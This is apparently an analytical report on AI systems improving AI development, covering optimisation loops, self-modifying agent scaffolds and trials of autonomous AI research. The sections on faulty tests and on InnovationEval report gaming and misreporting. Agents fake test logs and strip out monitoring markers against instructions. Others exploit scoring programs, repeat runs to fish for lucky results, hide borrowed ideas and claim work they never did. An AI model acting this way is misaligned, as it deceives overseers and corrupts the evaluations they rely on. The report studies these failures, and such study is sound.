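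By May 2025, Google had been using a scheduling rule found by AlphaEvolve in its data centres for over a year, recovering an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, one of the basic calculations in a neural network. This sped up one of Gemini's kernels, the small programs that carry out such calculations on a chip, by 23% and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Automated experiments reduced the time needed to optimise a kernel from weeks of engineers' work to days.

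So Gemini models helped make the training of Gemini cheaper. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, calls this the "clearest existing example of AI output compounding into AI development". The output certainly fed into AI development, but it is less clear whether it compounded.

Suppose a training run takes 100 days and the faster kernel shortens it by one day. The kernel runs 23% faster, so it needs about 19% less time, which means it originally took up a little over five of the 100 days. A second 23% speed-up would save only about 0.8 days, and a third less than 0.7, because there is less kernel time left to cut. By Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast kernel would save only a little over five days in all.

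Google could instead use the spare day to train for longer. The next Gemini would then get about 1% more training for the same money, and it might be slightly better at finding further savings. The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues gives a rough estimate of this effect. On their mid-2026 figures, a 1% gain in efficiency eventually leads to a further gain of about 0.56%, which leads to another of about 0.31%, and so on. Each gain is about 56% of the one before, so the total, including the first 1%, is only about 2.3%.

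Google Cloud gives the same figures for scheduling and training in its customer description of the system. Neither account breaks the gains down by Gemini version, so it is unclear whether the savings grew or shrank over successive rounds. Google was still using the method in 2026, when engineers applied it to code for computing on encrypted data. Product manager Anant Nawalgaria reports that Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to cloud customers in July 2026.

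A scheduling rule for data centres is useful only for that task, but the loop that found it works on any problem whose solutions can be scored automatically. Google DeepMind tried the loop on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. The loop matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%.

People set up most of those problems in only hours, but a mathematical problem often comes with an obvious score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often discovered what they had failed to specify only after seeing the first results.

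### Autoresearch

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, an independent researcher and founding employee of OpenAI, released a much simpler loop called autoresearch. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model. The code then trains the model for five minutes and measures how well it predicts text it has not seen. The agent builds on the change if the score improves and undoes it otherwise. It may edit only one file. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) used the same task, with instructions that forbid changing the data, the time limit or the scoring code.

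The score is in bits per byte, which *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) defines as

bits per byte = −Σ log₂ p(correct piece of text) ÷ number of bytes

where p is the probability that the model gave to each piece before seeing it. If a model gives a probability of 1/8 to a four-byte word that does come next, the word costs three bits, or 0.75 bits per byte. Lower is better. Dividing by bytes makes the comparison fair between models that split text into pieces of different lengths.

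*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments over two days and found 20 improvements, a success rate of about 3%. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, still small by industry standards, and it trained 11% faster, so the gains carried over from the model on which the agent had found them. Tobias Lütke, head of the e-commerce company Shopify, tried the loop on company data and reported a 19% improvement after 37 experiments overnight.

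Each round starts with a better training file, but the agent that edits it stays the same, because the file trains a separate and much weaker model. Karpathy expects every frontier laboratory to close this gap by having swarms of agents tune small models, then trying the best ideas at larger and larger scales. He called the remaining work "just engineering", though he acknowledged that a frontier laboratory's training code is far larger than his 630 lines. His 11% result is encouraging, but it covers one step between two small models.

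Some critics said that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, a family of methods that companies have used for years to search automatically for better model designs. Karpathy replied that the older methods were far weaker, because his agent can write arbitrary code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up on the internet. He has a good case that the search has improved. But as in AutoML, a person still chooses the score and a machine searches for ways to raise it.

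The five-minute limit also affects what the agent finds. *AutoResearch-RL* argues that when two designs train for the same time on the same hardware, a difference in score reflects a real difference in capability, but this is true only for training runs of that length. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a similar loop with a 30-minute limit, in which an agent compared a twelve-layer design with an eight-layer one. The deeper network ran more slowly, processed about 14% less text and finished with a worse score, so the agent chose the shallower one. The deeper design might have done better with more training time, but a 30-minute test could not show that.

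### Anthropic's speed test

Claude models have improved quickly at this kind of search. Anthropic tests new models by having them make a small training program run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

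Claude builds on its earlier edits within an attempt, but nothing carries over to the next model's attempt. Anthropic does not say it uses the faster program to train Claude. The rise from 3 to 52 therefore measures how much better the models became, whatever the cause, and is not itself an example of feedback.

Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it should not be read as a speed-up of real training. AlphaEvolve's results suggest how large the difference can be. In code that Google was already using to train its best models, a good find produced a gain of 1%. The systems and dates differ, so the two figures do not measure the same skill, but wasteful code is much easier to speed up than code that experts have already tuned. The comparison between models is more informative than the figure of 52, because every model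 faces the same task.

### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds

In AlphaEvolve, autoresearch and Anthropic's test, the AI improves something other than itself. In the 2000s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a more ambitious design, the Gödel machine, which would rewrite any part of its own code once it had proved mathematically that the change would help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, because whether a change such as a new tool helps an agent depends on details of the model and the task that nobody can derive in advance.

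Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Their system starts with one coding agent, a scaffold around a fixed model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet). Each round has four steps.

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring, but any agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at a benchmark and proposes a new feature for its scaffold.
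3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code, and up to 200 in total if it is among the best. The system adds it to the archive as long as it still works, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The first agent solved 20% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source software. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50%. On Polyglot, a benchmark that uses several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. Changes to the scaffold let the agents view and replace parts of a file instead of the whole file, make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one. The model's weights never changed.

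The most important evidence for recursion comes from a control experiment in which Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the changes, instead of letting improved agents make them. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. They kept rising for longer in the full system, which suggests that agents that were better at coding were also better at improving agents. A second control, which kept only the latest agent instead of the whole archive, also did worse than the full system, because one bad change could spoil everything that followed.

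Some of the gains carried over to other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks in the scaffold that had evolved around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 19.0% in the original scaffold. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the score rose less, from 23.0% to 33.0%. Gains also carried over between benchmarks, but unevenly. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench doubled the starting score on Polyglot, while the one that evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%.

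However, the researchers had deliberately made the first agent basic, with just a terminal and a simple editor. After two weeks of computing, the best agent performed about as well as the best human-designed open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had reproduced, but worse than the leading commercial systems. Much of the rise from 20% to 50% may therefore have come from catching up with what human engineers already knew. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have brought further improvement, and say the capabilities of the underlying model limit the system.

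People also supplied the benchmark, the rules for choosing parents and the rules for the archive, and the agents could not change any of them. Later systems have loosened some of these restrictions. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by the success of its whole line of descendants. This measure suits recursive self-improvement better than the agent's own score, because a mediocre coder might still produce excellent successors. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a system called HyperAgents, in which agents can rewrite the procedure they use to modify themselves.

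### AIDE² and the ignition test

The Darwin Gödel Machine used coding as a stand-in for skill at AI research. In September 2026, the company Weco AI published AIDE², which measures research skill more directly. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two nested loops.

In the inner loop, a research agent gets some code, a score to improve and a fixed budget in dollars. Its tasks include training models, solving programming-contest problems and improving the scaffolds of other agents. The agent tries many changes and hands in one solution, which the system grades on data the agent has never seen. The outer loop improves the research agent's own code. A second agent reads the earlier versions and their grades and rewrites the best one. The system then runs the new version on all the tasks. If the new version's average grade beats the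 previous best, the second agent edits it next.

Over eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The average grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. By the end, the agent switched strategies when it got stuck and worked from a short summary instead of the full history of its attempts. The summary made its prompts about 50 times shorter on some benchmarks, so the same budget could allow more attempts.

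The researchers also tested the agents on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection. The third and fourth columns show the best agents at steps 47 and 85 of the run.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Step 47 | Step 85 | Weco's own agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
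| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |
| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |

The gains transferred even to weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the selection tasks. But they shrank over time. Nearly all the improvement came by step 47, and after that only the ALE-Bench score rose by much. The first two successful rewrites came within six steps, and the other five took 79 more. This slowdown is not surprising, because records get harder to beat when a loop keeps only new ones, but in an intelligence explosion the gains would speed up.

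AIDE² was also less recursive than it sounds. Each accepted rewrite became the research agent that the system edited next, but Weco's own agent made all the edits throughout the main run. Weco's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7, while the research agents ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. Because the research agents did none of the editing, a better one could not speed up the search for the next.

Srikanth and colleagues tested separately whether it would, in what they call the ignition test. The best agent from step 47 did the editing in three new runs of 50 steps, and Weco's agent did it in three others. All six runs started from the same research agent. Final grades averaged 0.780 with the evolved agent editing and 0.782 with Weco's. The evolved agent's runs got close to their final grades after about 20 steps, and Weco's after about 40. The researchers call the result inconclusive because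 each agent had only three runs and the runs differed widely.

This experiment comes closer than the others to testing whether each gain enlarges the next, but it was small. If the difference in speed held up in a larger trial, it would be evidence that better research agents are faster at improving research agents. The equal final grades would still suggest that better and worse agents reach the same limit, at least while the underlying models stay fixed. The researchers say that a decisive version would cost too much, because every step of every run involves testing a whole research agent on many tasks.

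### How far people have left the loop

Chen and colleagues classify self-improving systems by who or what validates the improvements. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change, such as an engineer approving code written by an agent. With a human on the loop, an automatic test evaluates each change, while people check the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system makes, validates and applies its own changes without human review.

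Autoresearch and AIDE² ran for days without anyone approving individual changes, but people set up the tests, examined the results and decided what to do with them. Both systems fit best in the middle category, where Chen and colleagues also place most of the work they survey.

Chen and colleagues call self-improvement bounded if a system works towards a fixed external test, and open-ended if the system also changes the test or the mechanism that improves it. Closing the loop would not by itself make a system open-ended. Nearly all the papers in their survey describe bounded systems. The five systems here are also bounded, though they differ in which parts are fixed.

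| System | What the AI changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Programs for a chosen problem | Gemini's weights during the search, the search method, the evaluator |
| Autoresearch | Training code for a small model | The agent, the data, the time limit, the score |
| Anthropic's speed test | A small training program | Claude's weights, the goal, the correctness checks |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own scaffold | The model, the archive rules, the benchmark |
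| AIDE² | The scaffold of a research agent | Both models, the editing agent in the main run, the tasks, the rule for accepting changes |

A system can remain bounded even if it retrains its model. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly attacks a model to find unsafe behaviour, searches for a training method that reduces it, and trains a new version, which becomes the target of the next round. The researchers call the process recursive only in a limited sense, because the search procedure and the evaluation stay the same.

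The classification takes the objective as given, as Chen and colleagues point out, so it leaves out one part of autonomy. A system that validated all its own changes would count as a closed loop even if a person had chosen its goal.

### When the test is wrong

A loop of this kind keeps changes that raise the score, and sometimes the easiest way to raise it is to cheat. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI reported that its AI CUDA Engineer had made some common machine-learning kernels 10 to 100 times faster. Some of the kernels were bogus because the system had found a way to cheat the evaluation, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025).

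The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Sakana AI helped to develop, also cheated. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes an agent that was supposed to run tests on its code but instead wrote a fake log showing that the tests had passed. The log became part of the record the agent worked from, and it continued as though its code had passed. The researchers gave the system a new score that penalised made-up tool use and asked it to fix the problem. In many cases it did. In some, it removed the markers the researchers used to detect the behaviour, despite explicit instructions to leave them alone, and one agent that did this got a perfect score.

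Cheating does more damage in a loop than in a single test. An agent with a falsely high score is more likely to be chosen as the parent of new agents, which may inherit the trick, and later changes then build on a false improvement. Random error has a similar effect. In AIDE², a version that scored well by luck would become the new standard, and the system would reject better versions that had ordinary luck.

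People can make cheating harder. The loop in *Infinity Machine* discards any trained model the agent submits, keeps only the code, and trains a new model from scratch on a separate machine before calculating the score. AIDE² selects agents on grades they never see, and its agents seem to have cheated less as the run went on. Srikanth and colleagues had them speed up kernels in an isolated test, then checked whether the gains held in real training programs. The starting agent had gamed the test in 55% of the 38 cases and Weco's own agent in 39%. The final agent did better than both without being selected for this, but it still gamed the test in 32%.

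An unreliable test is still better than none. Chen and colleagues rank evaluators from most to least trustworthy: formal proof checkers, running the code, AI judges, and a model's confidence in its own answer. They find that systems with evaluators near the top of this list have shown the strongest self-improvement. They call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law, but it fits the systems in this section, which all judge code mainly by running it.

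Without an outside check, self-improvement loops tend to repeat themselves instead of making progress. In an experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work ten times. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and the later revisions mostly reworded the earlier ones. When the researchers added one outside check in the third round, the models started making progress again. Training a model on its own judgement can be even worse, because it rewards the model most for the mistakes it is most confident about.

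Training can also fail when the check is reliable. In one study of training for code, models improved and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes to a success rate near zero, even though the reward depended on a real test of whether the code worked.

### Can AI build the evaluator too?

People who expect AI to improve itself without human help can reply that evaluators are software too, so AI could also improve them. Researchers have begun to try this. Chen and colleagues describe the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the tests evolve alongside the agents so that agents cannot succeed by mastering one fixed benchmark. Other systems refine the scoring rubrics for their own research reports or train a model to judge its own answers better.

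The most impressive example in the survey is A-Evolve-Training, an autonomous system that ran the later stages of training for a model with 30 billion parameters. Over several weeks and four rounds, it proposed changes to the data and methods, launched the training runs and decided what to keep. Its result scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard and placed eighth out of roughly 4,000. The best human entry scored 0.87. Partway through, the internal score it used to guide its choices kept reaching new highs while its results on the external target stayed flat. The system detected this and began to treat a high internal score as a warning sign.

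That is what a self-improving system would need to do when its evaluator stops working. But this system could detect the problem only because it could compare the first score with a second one that came from outside. People had also set the objective and the range of methods it could try. When the evaluator is automated this way, people still contribute, but at a higher level. If nothing outside the loop checks the new evaluator, and it misses the same errors as the agent, it will approve them.

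It is unclear how much outside checking a loop needs, and it could be very little. Some results can be checked by measuring them without a person involved, because a faster kernel finishes sooner and a better model solves more problems. This is a strong argument that AI could validate much of the engineering in AI development by itself. The argument is weaker for choosing research directions, where results may take months and a great deal of computing power. In a benchmark of 1,099 research proposals that Chen and colleagues cite, twelve frontier models were consistently too optimistic about which proposals were sound.

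Models could get better at that task, since researchers can compare the models' verdicts with those of expert reviewers. Chen and colleagues think that deciding which questions to ask is a separate problem. Even with an accurate evaluator, a loop can keep improving its answers to a question that is no longer worth answering, without any sign of the problem in its score.

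## Experiments on AI doing AI research by itself

Most research starts without a score to measure progress. A researcher has to turn a vague question into an experiment, decide what would count as an answer, and notice when an approach has failed. Since 2025, several groups have tested whether AI can do all of this in AI research. The hardest part of designing these tests is grading the results.

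### The AI Scientist-v2

In 2025, Sakana AI submitted three papers by its system, The AI Scientist-v2, to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The system comes up with an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. The reviewers did not know who had written each paper. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), one scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team then withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Workshops accept less developed work than the main conference does. The same year, a system called Zochi got a paper into the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language technology, although people helped to prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

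Kirgis and colleagues consider acceptance weak evidence of research ability. NeurIPS, another leading conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. AI-written papers are also cheap to produce, so a developer can submit many and report only the successes. If each paper had a 20% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted three would have a 49% chance of getting at least one accepted. Sakana AI's result showed that AI could produce a passable workshop paper from start to finish, but it did not show how often AI could do so.

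### Weak models supervising strong ones

Anthropic's April 2026 experiment used a number instead of reviewers. The problem stands in for a future one, in which people have to supervise AI that is more intelligent than they are. A weak model labels training examples, for instance by choosing the better of two chatbot replies, and gets many of them wrong. A stronger model then has to learn from those labels and do as well as if they had all been correct. The score is the share of the performance gap that it recovers:

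performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy after training on correct labels − weak teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels. A student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap and scores 0.5.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days. In the example above, that is the difference between 64.6% and 79.4% accuracy. The agents ran for a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000. One of their methods trained the strong model only on the half of the examples whose labels best fitted the model's own internal representation of the data. It scored 0.75, and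 Wen and colleagues describe it as alien, unlike most of the other methods, which were based on simple and intuitive ideas.

The comparison with people was uneven because the researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would also have worked only 112 hours. But agent hours are cheap, so the result is still of great practical interest even if a larger human team could have matched it.

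Besides the problem and the score, people gave each agent a different, loosely described research direction. Agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few similar ideas, improved more slowly and finished with a lower score. But when the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, the agents did worse, because they rushed into full training runs instead of first testing an idea on a smaller scale.

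The agents also found ways to cheat. They could submit answers to the scoring program as often as they liked, so an agent could learn the correct label for a test question by changing its answer and checking whether the score rose. On a set of mathematics problems, the agents noticed that the most common answer was often right, which let them ignore the weak teacher. On coding problems, they ran the programs to see which worked. The researchers had not predicted these tricks. They used the chat data for the main experiment because it was harder to cheat on, and kept mathematics and coding to test whether the methods worked elsewhere. The best method worked on both, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code.

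Anthropic also tried one of the better methods, which had scored 0.78 in the experiment, on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of extracting the model's judgements was too crude, and that the idea itself may be sound. They did not report a production trial of the method that scored 0.97.

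In an August 2026 follow-up, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks of problems such as deception and flattery. For deception, Claude's best method beat the ideas of experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. This is better evidence of transfer than the first experiment gave, though people again supplied the benchmarks.

### InnovationEval

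*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a more open task in which Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyse the results and keep going until they succeeded or gave up. Each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time, worth thousands of dollars, and a strong existing method to beat. They had no internet access, and the models had not seen the human paper in training.

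The paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO. In ordinary training by reward, a model that writes a faulty program gets only a signal that it failed. SDPO also uses information about why it failed, such as an error message. Given this information, the model can often identify which parts of its answer were wrong, so it acts as its own teacher. Training then makes the answers it gives without the information more like those it would give with it. The idea is simple to describe, but someone first had to realize that a model given this feedback could replace a separate teacher.

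No agent found a comparable method. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar amounts of training time and excluded gains that did not come from the method itself, the figure fell to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier techniques. Claude Fable 5's method had almost no effect, achieving 2% of SDPO's gain according to the full report (Owen, 2026).

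Both models made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs. A useless method will sometimes beat the baseline by luck, and an agent that keeps only the best run can present that luck as progress. Both models recognised this in their working notes. Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. In the final write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out. Both also presented borrowed ideas as new. A laboratory would have to check all such work by hand, which removes much of the benefit of delegating it.

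While Epoch AI was finishing the study, newer models came out that probably had the SDPO paper in their training data, so for them the task tested memory and implementation more than invention. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. Its write-up never mentioned SDPO, although the model had searched the starting code for that name. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. The researchers also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it too fell short of the published result. So the models were held back both by a lack of ideas and by trouble making a known idea work.

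The test needs a new paper whenever models learn the old one, which will make it hard to tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or an easier paper. It also compares AI with a successful piece of human research. Many researchers try to improve training methods and fail, and their failed attempts do not become well-known papers. Epoch AI did not give human researchers the same 3,000 hours and ask them to find something as good as SDPO, so the 15% does not show how the models compare with a typical researcher.

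### The questions of two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues evaluated agents without a score. In the summer of 2026, they took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet published, and gave each question to an agent. Researchers who had written the papers then reviewed what the agent wrote. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the reviewers have already spent months on the same question.

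One agent had to find out whether developers can separate, measure and adjust a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other had to build an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical or financial records. The alarm should go off when changes in the data have made the model less accurate, but not when the changes are harmless. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had $3,000 to spend on running the model, further credit for chips, full internet access and five days, which the researchers later extended to six.

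The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the one on personality 2 out of 6 and the one on the alarm 1 out of 6, the lowest possible score. The agents read the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers, so the rejections were not due to their getting stuck on technical problems. People fixed one bug in the scaffold and, once the drafts were finished, asked for clearer writing. The reviewers thought the agents' opening hypotheses were sensible and close to their own early ideas, and found a few minor results interesting.

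The agents went wrong when they had to decide what their results meant and what to do next. The personality agent had planned to explore for about 42 hours and compare three methods. It got some encouraging results from the first, ignored the others and stopped exploring after five hours. The alarm agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. It had more than 100 hours left, but it tried no others and wrote a paper arguing that no such alarm was possible. Viet Nguyen, a reviewer, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because a few failed attempts cannot show that every attempt would fail.

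Both agents could send drafts to a second AI that acted as a conference reviewer. It never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But it listed serious flaws alongside trivial ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims until the papers no longer overstated their results but contained little of substance. They also put too much trust in the most lenient of three outside reviewing tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

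They managed time and money badly as well. The two runs cost $1,130 and $1,235 of the $3,000 available, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. One agent declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another negative review. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents have little sense of how much they can do in an hour, perhaps because they learned about deadlines from human writing. The agents also lost track of instructions during the project. Both papers broke the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

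A rerun of the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own scaffold, also produced no new contribution, which makes it less likely that one model or one scaffold caused the earlier failure. GPT-5.6 Sol spent the full $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had too little left to test the best one properly. It did find real data to work with, whereas Claude had relied mainly on artificial changes.

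The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches to the questions. The researchers who ran the study also acknowledge that some of them are publicly sceptical of imminent self-improvement. Before the study, they asked 12 collaborators for predictions. The median forecast gave the agents a 30% chance of writing an acceptable paper, and nearly all who answered the question on engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The agents did not get stuck in this way, which suggests the study was not simply set up to confirm what its designers believed.

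The instructions may have contributed to the weak papers. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had failed, so the obvious option was to write a paper about a negative result. A human researcher might instead have written to a supervisor and started again.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has also run a different kind of test, using tasks from its own staff's work. Many of these tasks are ordinary parts of a research job and do not require a discovery. They include planning research projects, running pilot experiments, analysing data, designing graphics and drafting short articles. In October 2026, six models attempted 11 such tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff judged the results by the standards they apply to one another, on a scale where 100% means that Epoch AI could hand the task over.

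Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%. Both models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing to finish their work, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported this as an important finding about the models' abilities. A careful researcher would have suspected the set-up first, and an error like this can mislead anyone who builds on the result.

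*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a second round, in which none of six models met the staff standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's capability index. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious weakness if AI is to judge its own research.

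The finding that no task met the standard is weaker evidence of AI's limits than it seems. Epoch AI had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt. Staff now leave part of that work to AI. If Epoch AI drops tasks as models master them, the remaining tasks will always seem too hard for AI, however much of the job it has taken over.

### What a score changes

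The results look contradictory until one compares how each test defined success.

| Test | Measure of success | Comparison with people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist-v2 (2025) | Anonymous workshop review | The workshop's usual threshold | One of three papers passed |
| Weak-to-strong supervision (April 2026) | Share of a performance gap | 0.23, after two researchers' seven days | 0.97 |
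| Shadow evaluations (summer 2026) | Review by experts on the question | Papers that took months | 2 and 1 out of 6 |
| InnovationEval (October 2026) | Gain over a strong existing method | One successful published method | 15% and 2% of its gain |
| Epoch AI's own work (November 2026) | Staff standards | 100% | Best average 82%, no task at the standard |

An agent with a reliable score can try hundreds of ideas and keep the best without knowing beforehand which are good. Wen and colleagues therefore question whether automated research needs taste, or only a wide enough variety of ideas. They expect that the scarce human contribution will become designing tests that agents can work towards without gaming them.

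A failed experiment on an open question does not show what to try next. The alarm agent needed to work out whether its artificial data were a fair test, or whether a different kind of alarm would be more useful. More attempts at the original plan could not answer either question. When its AI reviewer said the evidence was insufficient, the agent scaled back its claims instead of looking for better evidence.

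InnovationEval does not fully fit this explanation, because its agents had a score and still failed. Two differences from the weak-to-strong experiment may explain the failure. Each training run by Anthropic's agents took less than two hours. Those agents also started from methods that recovered only about a fifth of the gap, while Epoch AI's agents had to improve on a method that was already strong. The optimisation loops in the previous section likewise gained far more on inefficient code than on code that experts had already tuned. A score seems to help most when trials are short and there is still plenty of room for improvement.

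As in those loops, agents gamed the measurements in both the weak-to-strong experiment and InnovationEval, but Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in their experiment. Their agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and the main agent caught five cases in which its helpers had invented or misreported results. This may be because the agents had no score to raise, but AI systems can still be dishonest when they work on open questions. According to Inc. Russia, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry. About 114 of the 135 resulting papers failed a check of scientific integrity, most often because the systems described work they had not done.

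### How far the pattern holds

The three main experiments on AI research cover only four research questions between them. Such studies are small because they take so much expert time. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the shadow evaluation team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. With so few questions, an unlucky choice of topic could have changed the result.

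Larger tests support the same conclusion. None of the 135 papers in the Carnegie Mellon test met all the requirements of the scientists who set the problems. That test was flawed because GPT-6 Astra judged the papers and also got the highest score, and human scientists agreed with its judgments of quality only about two thirds of the time. The FrontierML benchmark is closer to AI research. It gave five models 25 machine-learning problems, with 12 hours and powerful chips for each, and had them design their own experiments and measures of success. All five fell short of the target, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026).

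Rapid turnover of models is a greater problem for the negative results. The shadow evaluations used Claude Opus 4.8, and by November Epoch AI was testing Claude Fable 5.2. If the two rounds of Epoch's staff test are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose from 65% to 82% in about a month, while OpenAI's stayed at 65%. Kirgis and colleagues also note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so the model's score of 2% on InnovationEval may understate what the company can achieve internally.

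Developers could also use training to improve a model's judgement, by rewarding it for research that an AI reviewer approves of, just as they now reward it for code that passes tests. The shadow evaluations give some reason to think this might work, because the agents' own AI reviewer consistently rejected the two papers that human experts also rejected. But a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well, so these two cases don't show whether it would recognise a good paper.

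The choice of tasks could matter more than any of this. A NeurIPS paper has to be original and interesting to other researchers, whereas a company only needs its next model to be better. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research rather than on raising well-defined scores. If it is mostly raising scores, AI could greatly speed up the development of its successors while still failing to write a publishable paper. If progress depends on occasional ideas like SDPO, it would still be limited by how quickly people can find them, and agents would mainly shorten the work that follows.

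## Trials and surveys of how much AI speeds up people's work

AI can speed up its own development even if it cannot do research alone, because people can give it the tasks it does well. This is the weakest claim about self-improvement and should be the easiest to test, since researchers can compare people working with and without AI. But such trials have given conflicting results, and they have become harder to run as people have come to depend on AI.

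### METR's randomised trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. In two earlier trials, developers had been 21% and 56% faster with AI, but on artificial tasks that were a poor guide to everyday work. METR instead had 16 experienced programmers work on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. When AI was allowed, programmers could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden, at about two hours each.

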